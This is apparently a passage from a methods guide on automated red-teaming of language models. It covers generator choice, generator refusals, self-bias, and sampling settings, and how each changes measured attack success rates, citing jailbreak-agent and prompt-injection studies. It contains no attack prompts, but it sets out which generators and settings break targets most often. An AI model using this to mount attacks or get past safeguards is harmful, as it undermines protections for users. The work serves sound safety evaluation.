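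| Target | Generator: 3.6 Flash | Generator: 3.7 Flash | Generator: 3.8 Flash | Generator: 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 18% | 30% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 23% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
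| Mean | 57.9% | 57.9% | 61.3% | 76.9% |

The strongest generator, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded most often on every target, which agrees with the earlier study. But the three Flash models hardly differ on average, so almost all the evidence that capability matters comes from this one model.

The choice of generator matters more for some targets than for others. Replacing 3.8 Flash with Argon as generator multiplies the odds of success against both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash by about five. The sigmoid predicts the same factor for targets with similar curves. A fivefold increase in the odds raises a middling success rate by almost 40 percentage points, but a rate already above 90% can rise by less than 10.

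The row for Gemini 4 Argon shows the danger of relying on a weak generator. Three generators had zero successes in 100 scenarios, which would normally suggest, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3%. The fourth succeeded in 13% of scenarios. The confidence limit accounts only for sampling error with the generator the tester used.

Even the order of the targets can depend on the generator. Gemini 3.7 Flash looks slightly safer than 3.8 Flash with the two weakest generators and slightly less safe with the two strongest. The size of the advantage with the weakest generators differs between 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash. The gaps between the two targets are only three to five scenarios out of 100, so they may well be due to chance. Gemini 4 Argon is the most robust target with all four generators, and that conclusion is much more reliable.

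#### Where capability is a poor guide

A model with a high general score does not necessarily write effective test prompts. In the faithfulness test by Alotaibi and colleagues, the most successful of the eight generators was Phi-3.5-mini, a small model. Its questions led Llama-3.1-70B to an unfaithful answer 13.0% of the time, compared with 7.3% for the much larger Qwen2-72B and 2.9% for Llama-3.1-70B itself. The study's judges were unreliable, which may explain some of the difference.

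Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, found an even wider spread among models that reason at length before answering. They gave four such models the same instructions and had them pursue 70 harmful requests in conversations with nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 obtained at least one reply with the highest harm rating on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%, and Qwen3 235B on 13%. Qwen3 often told the target what it was planning, or confused its role and tried to prevent the harmful reply. All four generators date from the first half of 2025.

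The ranking of generators also depends on which measure the tester uses. Grok 3 Mini ranks first by average harm over the whole conversation because it kept prompting for more after a success, while DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped.

Training a generator specifically for red-teaming can matter more than its general ability. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 85% for a trained generator on the kinds of goals it was trained for, compared with 34% for an untrained baseline. On other kinds of goals, scored by a different method, the gap was smaller, at 29% against 21%. A trained generator may therefore be much more effective on some topics than on others, which would distort a comparison between topics.

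For some behaviours, pressure makes little difference. In Bloom's test of self-preference, Gupta and colleagues found that a simple request to choose the best of several poems was enough to elicit the behaviour, and that more forceful or manipulative conversations did not elicit more of it.

### What the generator refuses to write

Models trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write harmful test prompts. Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *ATTCK-R* when they looked for a generator that would write prompts for 100 harmful goals. Llama-3.3-70B produced usable prompts for only 16%, 21% and 17% of the goals against three targets, and those prompts were typically weak. Of the models they tried, only the Qwen 3 family complied across the full range of goals.

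Lack of ability was probably not the obstacle. Panfilov and colleagues included the same Llama model among the generators from which they removed refusals, and in their study it scored 59% on MMLU-Pro, just below the highest score.

Refusals distort measurement because they are concentrated in certain topics. In the running example, topics A, B and C have failure rates of 5%, 20% and 60% and a quota of 200 prompts each. If the generator declines 80% of the requests for topic C, the set contains 40 prompts on that topic instead of 200, and they produce 24 failures instead of 120. With the 50 failures on A and B, the total is 74 failures on 440 prompts, and the ASR falls from 28.3% to 16.8%.

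What the tester does about the missing prompts changes the figure again.

| Treatment of the 160 missing prompts | Prompts counted | Failures | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None missing | 600 | 170 | 28.3% |
| Leave them out | 440 | 74 | 16.8% |
| Count them as safe replies | 600 | 74 | 12.3% |
| Ask again until C has 200 similar prompts | 600 | 170 | 28.3% |
| Ask again, but get only direct requests | 600 | 130 | 21.7% |

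Counting the missing prompts as safe replies is a mistake, because the target model never saw them. This can happen unnoticed when software records every unsuccessful attempt the same way.

Asking again works if the generator declines at random, but it may be declining to write the more provocative prompts. The last row uses the earlier split of topic C into direct requests (40% failure rate) and role-play requests (80%). If the generator writes only direct requests, the tester can fill the quota and still measure a failure rate of 21.7%.

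The tester could also keep the 40 prompts and give topic C its intended weight of one third. This brings the expected ASR back to 28.3%, again assuming that the surviving prompts are typical. However, the estimate is less precise with fewer prompts. The standard error of the rate on topic C is 7.7 percentage points with 40 independent prompts, compared with 3.5 points with 200.

Refusals can also hide differences between targets. Suppose a second target is as likely as the first to fail on A and B but fails on only 30% of prompts about C. The two targets fail on 28.3% and 18.3% of the full set, but on 16.8% and 14.1% of the reduced set, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.7.

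Open refusals are easier to detect than cases where a generator agrees to the task and then writes milder prompts than requested or stops partway through. In the conversations that Hagendorff and colleagues studied, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds once the target had begun to comply. A tester has to read some of the prompts on each topic to find such cases.

Refusals also need to be distinguished from technical faults. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which covers 400 runs of models trying to break into a test system, reports that its first draft confused the two and that a later audit had to reclassify the runs. Some Claude runs had ended because the provider's servers were overloaded and the test software did not retry. The paper recommends separate log entries for refusals and provider errors, and at least 30 runs for each combination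 of model and target. Thirty runs can reveal a generator that refuses most of the time, but the standard error of a rate near 50% would still be about nine percentage points.

For each topic, a report should give the number of prompts requested, refused, lost to errors and used. Refusals are likely to be less of a problem for tests of flattery or false premises, because little in those prompts would trigger one.

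### One strong generator, several generators or an open-weight one

The strongest available generator is the obvious choice for finding out whether a robust target can fail at all. Testers using any of the Flash models would have missed the 13% that only Gemini 4 Argon achieved against itself. A strong generator may also help more than a strong judge to guide the search. Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge helped to pick the most promising prompt, but the choice of judge made almost no difference to the ASR when they tried all 25 prompts.

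A single generator, even a strong one, is a weak basis for measuring a rate. Its preferences, pressure and refusals all affect the result, and writing more prompts with it does not average them out. Figures from Alotaibi and colleagues give a rough estimate of the size of this effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the ASRs with their eight generators have a mean of 5.5% and a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. Each ASR comes from 1,500 questions, so sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points.

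If a tester picked one generator at random from a large pool like this one, its ASR would typically lie 2.6 points from the pool's average. Quadrupling the number of questions would barely change this gap, but dividing the original 1,500 questions among four generators would cut it to about 1.3 points, at little extra cost. The eight models were not a random sample, and judge errors contributed to the spread, so the exact figures matter less than the comparison. Where the generator has a large effect, adding generators improves the estimate far more than adding prompts.

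Using a mix of generators also reduces the influence of self-bias, the advantage a model may have on tests it wrote. For example, in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 each ran all 181 test scenarios with every target, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Anthropic still advises reading the scores mainly as comparisons between targets, because their absolute level depends on a largely arbitrary mix of scenarios.

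How testers should combine results from several generators depends on the question they want to answer. In the study by Hagendorff and colleagues, for 97% of the requests, at least one of the four generators obtained the highest harm rating. This figure measures how many requests some generator can get through, and it cannot fall as testers add generators. The average over the four generators is 65%, but it depends on which generators are included and would be 83% without Qwen3 235B. Readers need the list of generators and the result for each one to interpret either figure.

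Reporting results separately for each generator also shows which conclusions depend on the generator. If one target is safer than another with every generator, that is stronger evidence than a difference in their averages. If the targets' ranking changes between generators, the tester should report that change rather than only an average.

Testers can store an open-weight generator, whose weights anyone can download, and run the exact same model years later, whereas a provider can change or retire a hosted model. Outsiders have no access to some specialised generators, such as OpenAI's internal model in *GPT-Red* (2026). Kurakin and colleagues had trouble comparing their attack method with earlier ones because most developers of such methods share neither the code nor the generator.

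Open-weight generators can be weaker attackers. In a further experiment, Kurakin and colleagues used three open-weight models as generators. Against Gemini 3.6 Flash, these models succeeded in 85% to 91% of scenarios, compared with 97% when Gemini 4 Argon was the generator. Against Argon itself, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each succeeded in about 3% and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash in none, compared with 13% for Argon as generator. The open-weight models were therefore adequate for testing a weak target but found far fewer failures in a strong one than Argon did. A stored model also doesn't improve, so the reasoning behind the sigmoid implies that it will succeed less often as targets get better.

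A sensible compromise for a long-running benchmark is to keep one open-weight generator fixed, so that results stay comparable over time, and add two or more strong current models from different developers, to check whether a falling ASR holds against stronger attacks. Each generator should fill the same quotas and have its own line in the results.

Testers should choose the generators before they see how the models they want to evaluate perform, so that they can't pick the ones that give the result they want. The experiment with altered models suggests a way to choose. The tester uses each candidate generator to test a model instructed to show the behaviour and the same model without those instructions, then drops any candidate whose results don't distinguish the two. By that standard, GPT-5 would have been a poor choice for measuring growing cheerfulness, whatever its scores on general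 benchmarks.

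## Testing a model on prompts it wrote itself

The same model often serves as both generator and target, as GPT-4o did in the persona experiment by Deng and colleagues. If a model does better or worse on prompts because it wrote them, its attack success rate is not comparable with those of other models. Studies of ordinary benchmarks have found that models usually do better on questions they wrote themselves. There is little evidence for red-team prompts, and it is unclear whether models do better or worse on their own.

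### Measuring self-bias

A model's raw score on its own test says little, because the model may simply write easier questions than people do. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore divide the score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test. They call the result relative performance and define

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-written test.

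In an invented example, a model answers 63% of its own questions correctly and the reference models average 52.5%, so its relative performance is 63 / 52.5 = 1.20. On a human-written test of the same subject, it scores 77% against an average of 70%, so its relative performance is 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10, even though its raw score was 14 points lower on its own test.

Yuan and colleagues had each of seven models write a mathematics test and a language-understanding test, then had all seven take every test. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Their self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models get 60% right, this corresponds to about six percentage points in mathematics and three and a half in language understanding.

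The self-bias figure for a single model can mislead because some of the seven models had probably seen the human-written questions in training, which raised their scores on those questions and lowered their apparent self-bias. The averages across the seven models don't have this problem, because the same models were the reference group. Their relative performances on any test therefore average exactly 1, and the human-written test drops out of the calculation. The 0.103 means that, on average, a model scored about 10% above the group's average on the mathematics tests it had written.

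### Wrong answers, familiar topics and familiar style

Yuan and colleagues traced self-bias to three sources and measured each one separately. They measured the effect of language style by having each model reword the human-written questions while keeping the answer key the same. They measured the effect of question domain by having OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reword each model's questions and write a new key. They measured the effect of wrong labels by pairing the human-written questions with a key from the model under test.

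| Source | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 0.092 | 67% | 0.055 | 80% |
| Question domain | 0.025 | 18% | 0.008 | 11% |
| Language style | 0.021 | 15% | 0.006 | 9% |
| Measured self-bias | 0.103 | | 0.058 | |

The three parts add up to more than the measured self-bias, so they overlap, and the percentages are shares of their sum.

Wrong labels matter a lot because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer to a question 80% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time. If it also writes the answer key, its answer matches the key 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A better model that gives the right answer 70% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise matches that key only 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38% of the time, so it scores lower than the weaker model.

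### What carries over to red-team prompts

Most red-team prompts have no answer key, so a judge scores the responses. If the judge is unrelated to the target, the largest source of self-bias should be absent, leaving question domain and language style as sources. This is an inference from mathematics and language tests. Some tests of invented facts do need a key, however, and if the generator writes it, wrong labels become a problem again.

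The remaining effects could also make a model look either safer or less safe on its own prompts. In a mathematics test, familiar wording should help the model. In a safety test, a model might recognise a harmful request more reliably in its own wording and refuse it, or it might comply more readily because the wording resembles text it handles well. A generator may also write mostly about the harms its developer trained it to refuse, which would make it look safer on its own prompts than on other people's.

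A model tested on its own prompts also grades its own replies if the generator serves as the judge. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges. After adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, it found that judges were modestly less likely to mark a reply from their own model family as unacceptable. But of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed almost no bias, so testers cannot correct for the bias by a standard amount.

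*Distill to Detect* (2026), which looks for hidden preferences planted in models, used Claude Haiku 4.5 both to conduct the test conversations and to judge them. Using the same model for both roles could skew a comparison between Claude models and others if the judge scores its own family more leniently or more harshly.

### Separating the test text from the judge

Translation tests can measure the two effects separately because software unrelated to the tested models can score translations. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages: Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. All three models translated every text into English, and an independent scoring program, MetricX-QE, rated the translations. In a second version, people had written the texts and the three models scored the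 translations. In a third, each model wrote the texts and scored the translations.

Xu and colleagues ranked the three translations of each text. The table shows how many places better a model ranked, on average, when it filled the role itself than when the other two models did.

| What the model supplied | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
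| Scores only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Texts and scores | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When the models supplied both, each of the three tests gave the top rank to the model that wrote it, so someone choosing a translation model would have picked a different one depending on which test they used.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because every model gained a larger advantage from supplying both the texts and the scores than from supplying the texts alone. Gemini and GPT-4.1 had a larger advantage when they only scored than when they did both, but the scoring-only version used different texts, so the results aren't directly comparable. The figures do support the view that scoring contributes more than writing the texts, so the first precaution in red teaming is to use an independent judge.

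#### Why the language matters

The advantage from the texts almost disappeared when the models wrote in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, falling to within 0.08 places of zero for all three. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the models' skill in each language. All three wrote varied texts in English, but in Bemba and Aymara each used its own narrow set of patterns, and 22% of Gemini's texts degenerated into repeating the same words. Gemini was slightly better than the others at cleaning up this repetition when it translated its own texts.

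To test whether variety matters, they measured how closely each text resembled the five most similar texts by the same model, then kept the 50 most distinctive of each model's 200. Compared with keeping a random 50, this reduced the advantage from 0.21 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and turned Claude's small advantage into a slight disadvantage. That is a modest gain for discarding three quarters of the texts. When the models also scored the translations, the filter still helped Gemini but made almost no difference for GPT-4.1 or Claude.

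Asking the generator for an answer along with the prompt creates a further problem. Gemini's Bemba texts were much easier for it to translate when it also wrote the English translation at the same time. A generator asked for a prompt and a model reply might likewise avoid prompts it cannot answer well. Requesting only the prompt removes that source of bias, although self-bias persisted in the translation tests even without the accompanying translation.

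Xu and colleagues also had the three models write and score open-ended chat prompts, which are closer to red-team prompts. In English, Gemini and Claude had almost no advantage on their own tests. GPT-4.1 ranked 0.21 places better on its own test than on the others, but Gemini and Claude also ranked 0.11 to 0.12 places better on that test, so about half of GPT-4.1's apparent advantage was not specific to it. All three could rank better on the same test because ties were allowed. In Bemba, the three models' advantages on their own tests ranged from 0.18 to 0.39 places. If safety prompts behave the same way, self-bias matters more when testing in a language the generators write poorly than in English.

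### Reducing self-bias

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, Silencer, combines several generators and tries to remove each source of bias along the way.

1. Each generator proposes a list of attributes that the questions should vary, such as topic, with possible values for each. Every generator then reads all the lists, merges the best entries into one, and writes its questions from the merged list. This widens the range of subjects.
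2. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question without changing its meaning, so that no set keeps a single author's style.
3. All the generators answer each question. The original author compares their answers and reasoning with its own and corrects the key if necessary.
4. An algorithm combines the sets and gives more weight to those that agree with the rest.

The weighting method does not require a human-written test. It starts with equal weights and calculates each model's average score across all the sets. It then correlates the models' scores on each set with these averages and makes the weights proportional to the correlations. It repeats both steps with the new weights until the weights settle. With three generators and final correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the weights would be 45%, 40% and 15%, so a 600-question set would contain 270, 240 and 90 questions from the three generators.

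The next table shows the effect of adding these steps. The starting values are higher than before because the reference models in this experiment came from a larger pool. The correlation measures how well the reference models' scores on the generated test match their scores on a human-written one.

| Version of the test | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: correlation | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation |
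|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Plus an equal mix of generators | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Plus weighting | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full procedure raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and used about 30% more tokens.

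Mixing questions from several generators accounted for most of the reduction in the gain a model gets from answering its own questions, and dilution explains much of this effect. If a model gains 0.1 on its own questions and nothing on other models' questions, its gain on an equal mix is 0.033 with three generators and 0.014 with seven. Yuan and colleagues measured gains of 0.031 and 0.008.

For red-team prompts, testers can use pooled topics and cross-paraphrasing almost unchanged, though a model may refuse to reword a harmful request or may soften it. Correcting answer keys has no direct equivalent. Weighting the generators is riskier because it favors agreement, so a generator that alone finds a real weakness in one target could lose weight. An equal mix is safer and still achieves most of the improvement.

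Even a test set with equal numbers of prompts from each generator is fair only if every target wrote the same share of it. Suppose a target would fail on 20% of prompts by other models but only 12% of equally difficult prompts that it wrote itself. If it wrote a quarter of the test set, its ASR falls from 20% to 18%, while the ASR of a target that wrote none of the prompts is not reduced. Testers can avoid this by using only generators from outside the targets' families, or by giving each target's family an equal share. When neither is possible, they can report each target's result with and without its own prompts.

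### The nearest evidence from red teaming

No published study appears to have isolated self-bias on a fixed set of safety prompts. But a few red-teaming experiments included models tested on their own prompts, and their results allow a rough check for self-bias.

In the faithfulness test by Alotaibi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B each served as both generator and target. They gave unfaithful answers to 2.5% and 2.9% of their own questions, respectively. On each other's questions, the rates were 4.2% for the 8B model and 1.7% for the 70B model. The two models averaged 2.7% on their own questions and 2.9% on each other's, a difference smaller than its standard error of about 0.4 percentage points.

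This comparison cannot detect an advantage that the two Llama models might share. Their failure rate averaged 2.8% on questions from Llama generators and 6.4% on questions from the other six. Either the Llama models cope better with questions from their own family, or they write easier questions. Gemma-2-27b, from a different family, had success rates of only 2.5% and 2.2% against the same targets, so some generators do write easy questions. A target from outside the Llama family would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but there was none. Llama-3.1-70B was also one of the three judges.

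The prompt-injection results of Kurakin and colleagues allow a similar comparison of Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, which were about equally strong generators. Attacks succeeded in 42.7% of scenarios when the generator and target were the same model, and in 45.7% when they were two different Flash models. With 100 scenarios per pair, the three-point difference is only about one standard error. The generators also adapted their attacks to the target's replies, so the result might not hold for a frozen set of prompts. Panfilov and colleagues tested many more pairs, but analysed the capability gap between generator and target rather than self-bias.

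### A crossed design that would settle the question

To measure self-bias on safety prompts, a tester could have each model in a group write a prompt set and then run every set on every model. This crossed design produces a square table, like the invented example below, which shows ASRs for three models.

| Generator | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **14%** | 30% | 10% |
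| B | 30% | **34%** | 20% |
| C | 40% | 50% | **24%** |

Model A writes the weakest prompts and model C the strongest, whichever model they test. This mostly explains why target A has an apparent advantage of 21 points on its own prompts (it fails on 14% of them and on an average of 35% of the others), while target C has an apparent disadvantage of 9 points (it fails on 24% of its own and 15% of the others).

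The analysis has to allow for both the strength of each generator and the vulnerability of each target. A suitable model is

ASR for generator i and target j = overall mean + generator effect + target effect + γ (only if i = j) + noise,

where γ is the average effect of testing a model on its own prompts. In a complete square table, the best estimate of γ is the mean of the diagonal cells minus the mean of all the others. Here that is 24% − 30% = −6 points, so on average these models fail less often on their own prompts.

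Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, applied this model to an earlier experiment on a different question. In that experiment, five models wrote descriptions of products, research papers and films, and the same five then chose between each description and a human-written one. They often preferred the model-written text, but showed no clear preference for their own. The estimate of γ was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

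Żatuchin used a permutation test to check whether such a value could be due to chance. The test reassigns which model counts as each generator's "own" in every possible way and recalculates γ each time. Five models allow 120 assignments, and about 14% of them gave a value at least as high as the real one. With three models there are only six assignments, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, and a tester needs at least four models to reach the usual 5% threshold.

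An analysis that treated the individual choices as the unit of evidence gave a very different answer, with an estimate almost four standard errors from zero. That was misleading, because the cells of the table varied much more than the sampling of individual choices could explain. Some pairs of models simply interact in idiosyncratic ways, and more trials do not average this out. If σ is the standard deviation of this extra variation, p the typical rate, n the number of trials per cell and k the number of models, the standard error of γ is

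√[ (σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1) ].

Adding models is therefore much more efficient than adding prompts. Żatuchin calculates that five models with 3,000 trials per cell, or 75,000 trials in total, would have an 85% chance of detecting a five-point effect. Eight models with 200 trials per cell would have about the same chance with only 12,800 trials. These figures assume σ = 3.7 points and a typical rate of 70%, so a safety tester would need a pilot study to find the right values for red-team prompts.

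An experiment with eight models could use two from each of four families. The table would then have 8 cells for models tested on their own prompts, 8 for close relatives and 48 for unrelated pairs, which is enough to estimate a separate family effect. When Żatuchin reanalysed an experiment on how far four models relied on model-written rather than retrieved passages, sharing a family had nearly as large an effect as being the same model. Without a family term, close relatives would be counted as unrelated, and the estimate of γ would be too small.

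Besides following a common construction procedure with equal quotas, red-team testers should use a judge from outside all the model families and avoid selecting prompts by the failures they cause. *AutoBencher* (2024) describes two safety sets, one built around the weaknesses of Claude models and the other around those of GPT and Mistral models. Llama models did surprisingly well on both, probably because no one had searched for their weaknesses. If failure rates are very low, testers should fit the statistical model to log-odds rather than percentages, since a fall from 2% to 1% halves the number of failures but is a change of only one percentage point.

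To help explain any effect that appears, the tester could have a model from outside the group reword every prompt and then rerun the whole table. If γ shrinks towards zero, most of the effect came from the wording. If γ stays the same, the subjects and scenarios that each model chose are more likely the cause.

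## Setting temperature and other sampling controls

After choosing a generator and an instruction, a tester may still be able to control how the model picks each token. Temperature and top-p determine how often it picks a likely token over an unlikely one. Changing either setting alone changes the mix of prompts, and therefore the attack success rate (ASR). Many leading models no longer accept either setting, which leaves reasoning effort as the main control.

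### How temperature changes the mix

Before it writes a token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between probabilities and a high one narrows them. If one token is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 10,000 times as likely at 0.5 and only 10 times as likely at 2. The formula has no value at 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to take the highest-scoring token, although the output can still vary between runs.

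In the running example, a target fails on 5% of prompts about topic A, 20% about topic B and 60% about topic C. Suppose a generator without quotas picks each prompt's topic in a single draw, with scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. (In practice the topic emerges over several tokens.)

| Temperature | Topic A | Topic B | Topic C | ASR | Topics covered by ten prompts, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
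| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 7.6% | 1.9 |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 13.6% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% | 2.8 |

The attack success rate (ASR) is 2.6 times as high at a generator temperature of 2 as at 0.5, with the same target and instruction. A set of ten prompts misses topic C entirely 85% of the time at 0.5 and 13% of the time at 2. Coverage matters most to a tester looking for any failure at all.

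A higher temperature raises the ASR here only because the generator most often samples the topic on which the target is safest. If the scores were reversed, so that it sampled topic C most often, the ASR would fall from 54.4% at a temperature of 0.5 to 45.3% at 1 and 37.5% at 2. In both cases, raising the temperature moves the ASR towards 28.3%, its value when each topic gets an equal share of the prompts.

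Equal topic quotas keep the ASR at 28.3% at every temperature, as long as temperature does not change the mix of request types within a topic. In topic C, the target fails on 40% of direct requests and 80% of role-play requests. If the generator scores direct requests 1 and role-play requests 0, direct requests make up 88% of topic C at a temperature of 0.5, 73% at 1 and 62% at 2. The overall ASR is then 23.3%, 25.3% and 26.7%. The quotas therefore reduce the effect of temperature from about 12 percentage points to about 3.

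### How top-p removes rare choices

Top-p, or nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to p. It discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Google gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With top-p at 0.5, the model can sample only the first two.

At a temperature of 1, topics A and B have a combined probability of 91%, so a top-p of 0.9 discards topic C, while a top-p of 0.95 keeps it. The next table shows the ASR for several combinations, again without quotas.

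| Top-p | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cut-off) | 7.6% | 13.6% | 19.9% |
| 0.95 | 6.8% | 13.6% | 19.9% |
| 0.9 | 6.8% | 9.0% | 19.9% |
| 0.8 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 10.7% |

The ASR changes in jumps because the cut-off either keeps a topic or removes it entirely. Generating more prompts does not bring a removed topic back, and the tester cannot correct the result by giving the topic more weight, because it has no prompts to weight. At a low temperature, even the mild cut-off of 0.95 removes topic C.

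These figures are calculated with the temperature applied before the top-p cut-off. Some programs apply the cut-off first. At a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.9, that order would remove topic C and give an ASR of 10.7% instead of 19.9%. A tester who runs an open-weight generator should therefore record the software and its version along with the temperature and top-p. Top-k, a related setting, keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 2, topic C would disappear at every temperature.

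### Repeated prompts and broken prompts

Both ends of the temperature range cause problems. At the low end, the generator repeats itself. Suppose it writes each prompt by making ten separate choices, each among three options with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The most likely prompt, which takes the top-scoring option every time, makes up 24% of the output at a temperature of 0.5, 1.7% at 1 and 0.1% at 2. A set of 600 prompts would contain about 144 copies of it at 0.5, about 10 at 1 and usually one or none at 2.

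Repeated prompts make a set look larger than it is. If 200 prompts on topic C are 50 distinct prompts with four copies each, and the target answers every copy the same way, the standard error of the 60% failure rate is 6.9 percentage points instead of 3.5.

High temperatures are a problem because, although each unsuitable token is very unlikely, a vocabulary contains tens of thousands of them. Suppose that at every point in a prompt, one suitable token has a score of 20 and 50,000 unsuitable ones have a score of 0.

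| Temperature | Chance of a wrong token at each point | 100-token prompts without an error | 400-token prompts without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 99% | 96% |
| 1.2 | 0.29% | 75% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 7.5% | 0.04% | Almost none |

Sampling errors do less damage in real text, where several tokens would usually do and one odd word seldom ruins a prompt. Still, the example shows how quality can collapse over a narrow range of temperatures. It also shows why people combine a high temperature with top-p. A top-p of 0.9 would leave only the suitable token at all three temperatures, so every prompt would come out intact. But the same cut-off removed topic C earlier, because top-p filters by probability alone and so removes rare topics along with mistakes.

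Broken prompts usually lower the ASR. If 20% of the prompts on every topic are gibberish and the target answers them harmlessly, an ASR of 28.3% falls to 22.7%. Discarding them and generating replacements helps, but longer prompts are more likely to contain an error, so the prompts that remain are shorter on average than those the generator attempted. Suppose direct requests take 100 tokens and role-play requests 400, and the generator attempts equal numbers of each at a temperature of 1.2. After the tester replaces the broken prompts, role-play requests make up only 30% of the prompts on topic C, and the failure rate on that topic is 52% instead of 60%.

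*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a generator that revised a short text over several rounds and returned each version in JSON, a structured format that programs can read. In preliminary runs at a temperature of 0, the generator eventually kept returning the same revision, even though its instructions included its earlier attempts and their results. At 0.7 and above, the models followed instructions less well and produced badly formatted JSON. The researchers chose 0.5 as a compromise.

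That value is hard to generalise. Sneh and colleagues give no error counts. Their models date from 2024 and 2025, and two have 8 billion parameters or fewer. A generator that writes each prompt from scratch may repeat itself less than one that keeps revising the same text. Many interfaces can also now force a reply into a given JSON structure, which prevents formatting errors but doesn't keep prompts on the right subject.

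Testers are better off finding the usable temperature range for their own generator. They can generate 50 prompts at each of several temperatures, count the repeated and invalid prompts, and pick a temperature at which both are rare. As with the choice of generator, they should do this before they test any target model.

### Sameness that temperature does not cure

Raising the temperature does little to correct a model's strong preferences. In the news articles that Yu and colleagues generated, North American settings outnumbered African ones by about 97 to one. If the model chose the location in a single draw, doubling the temperature would reduce the ratio to its square root, or about 10 to one. A quota would make the numbers equal without changing the temperature.

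Raising the temperature fails completely for topics that the generator hardly ever produces, so a tester who wants prompts on such a topic has to ask for them. If the running example had a fourth topic, D, with a score of −6, its share would be 0.02% at a temperature of 1 and 0.9% at 2. It would reach 10% only at a temperature of about 6.5, where almost every token in the example of broken prompts would be wrong.

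Wen and Chaudhuri (2024) observe in *Synthesize, Partition, then Adapt* that raising the temperature often increases variety but lowers quality. They instead trained several versions of one model, each on a different part of the training data, and drew each answer from a randomly chosen version. The answers can vary even if every version always picks its top-scoring token. They tested this method on programming and language-understanding tasks with Code Llama 7B and Llama 2 13B, so the evidence for test prompts is indirect. Most testers would find it easier to use several existing generators, which also have different tendencies.

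Gupta and colleagues checked whether Bloom's diversity setting works by generating 50-conversation sets at six diversity levels, all testing whether a model goes along with a user's delusions. A model that wasn't given the level then rated the variety of each set as a whole from 1 to 10, and its ratings closely tracked the setting. Such ratings could also help compare sets generated at different temperatures, since Self-BLEU can miss changes in content.

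### Models that no longer accept these settings

Testers often cannot set the temperature on leading commercial models. Anthropic removed the option with Claude Opus 4.7, and both that model and Claude Opus 5 return an error for any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Recent versions of Anthropic's Python library don't define these settings, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave all three out.

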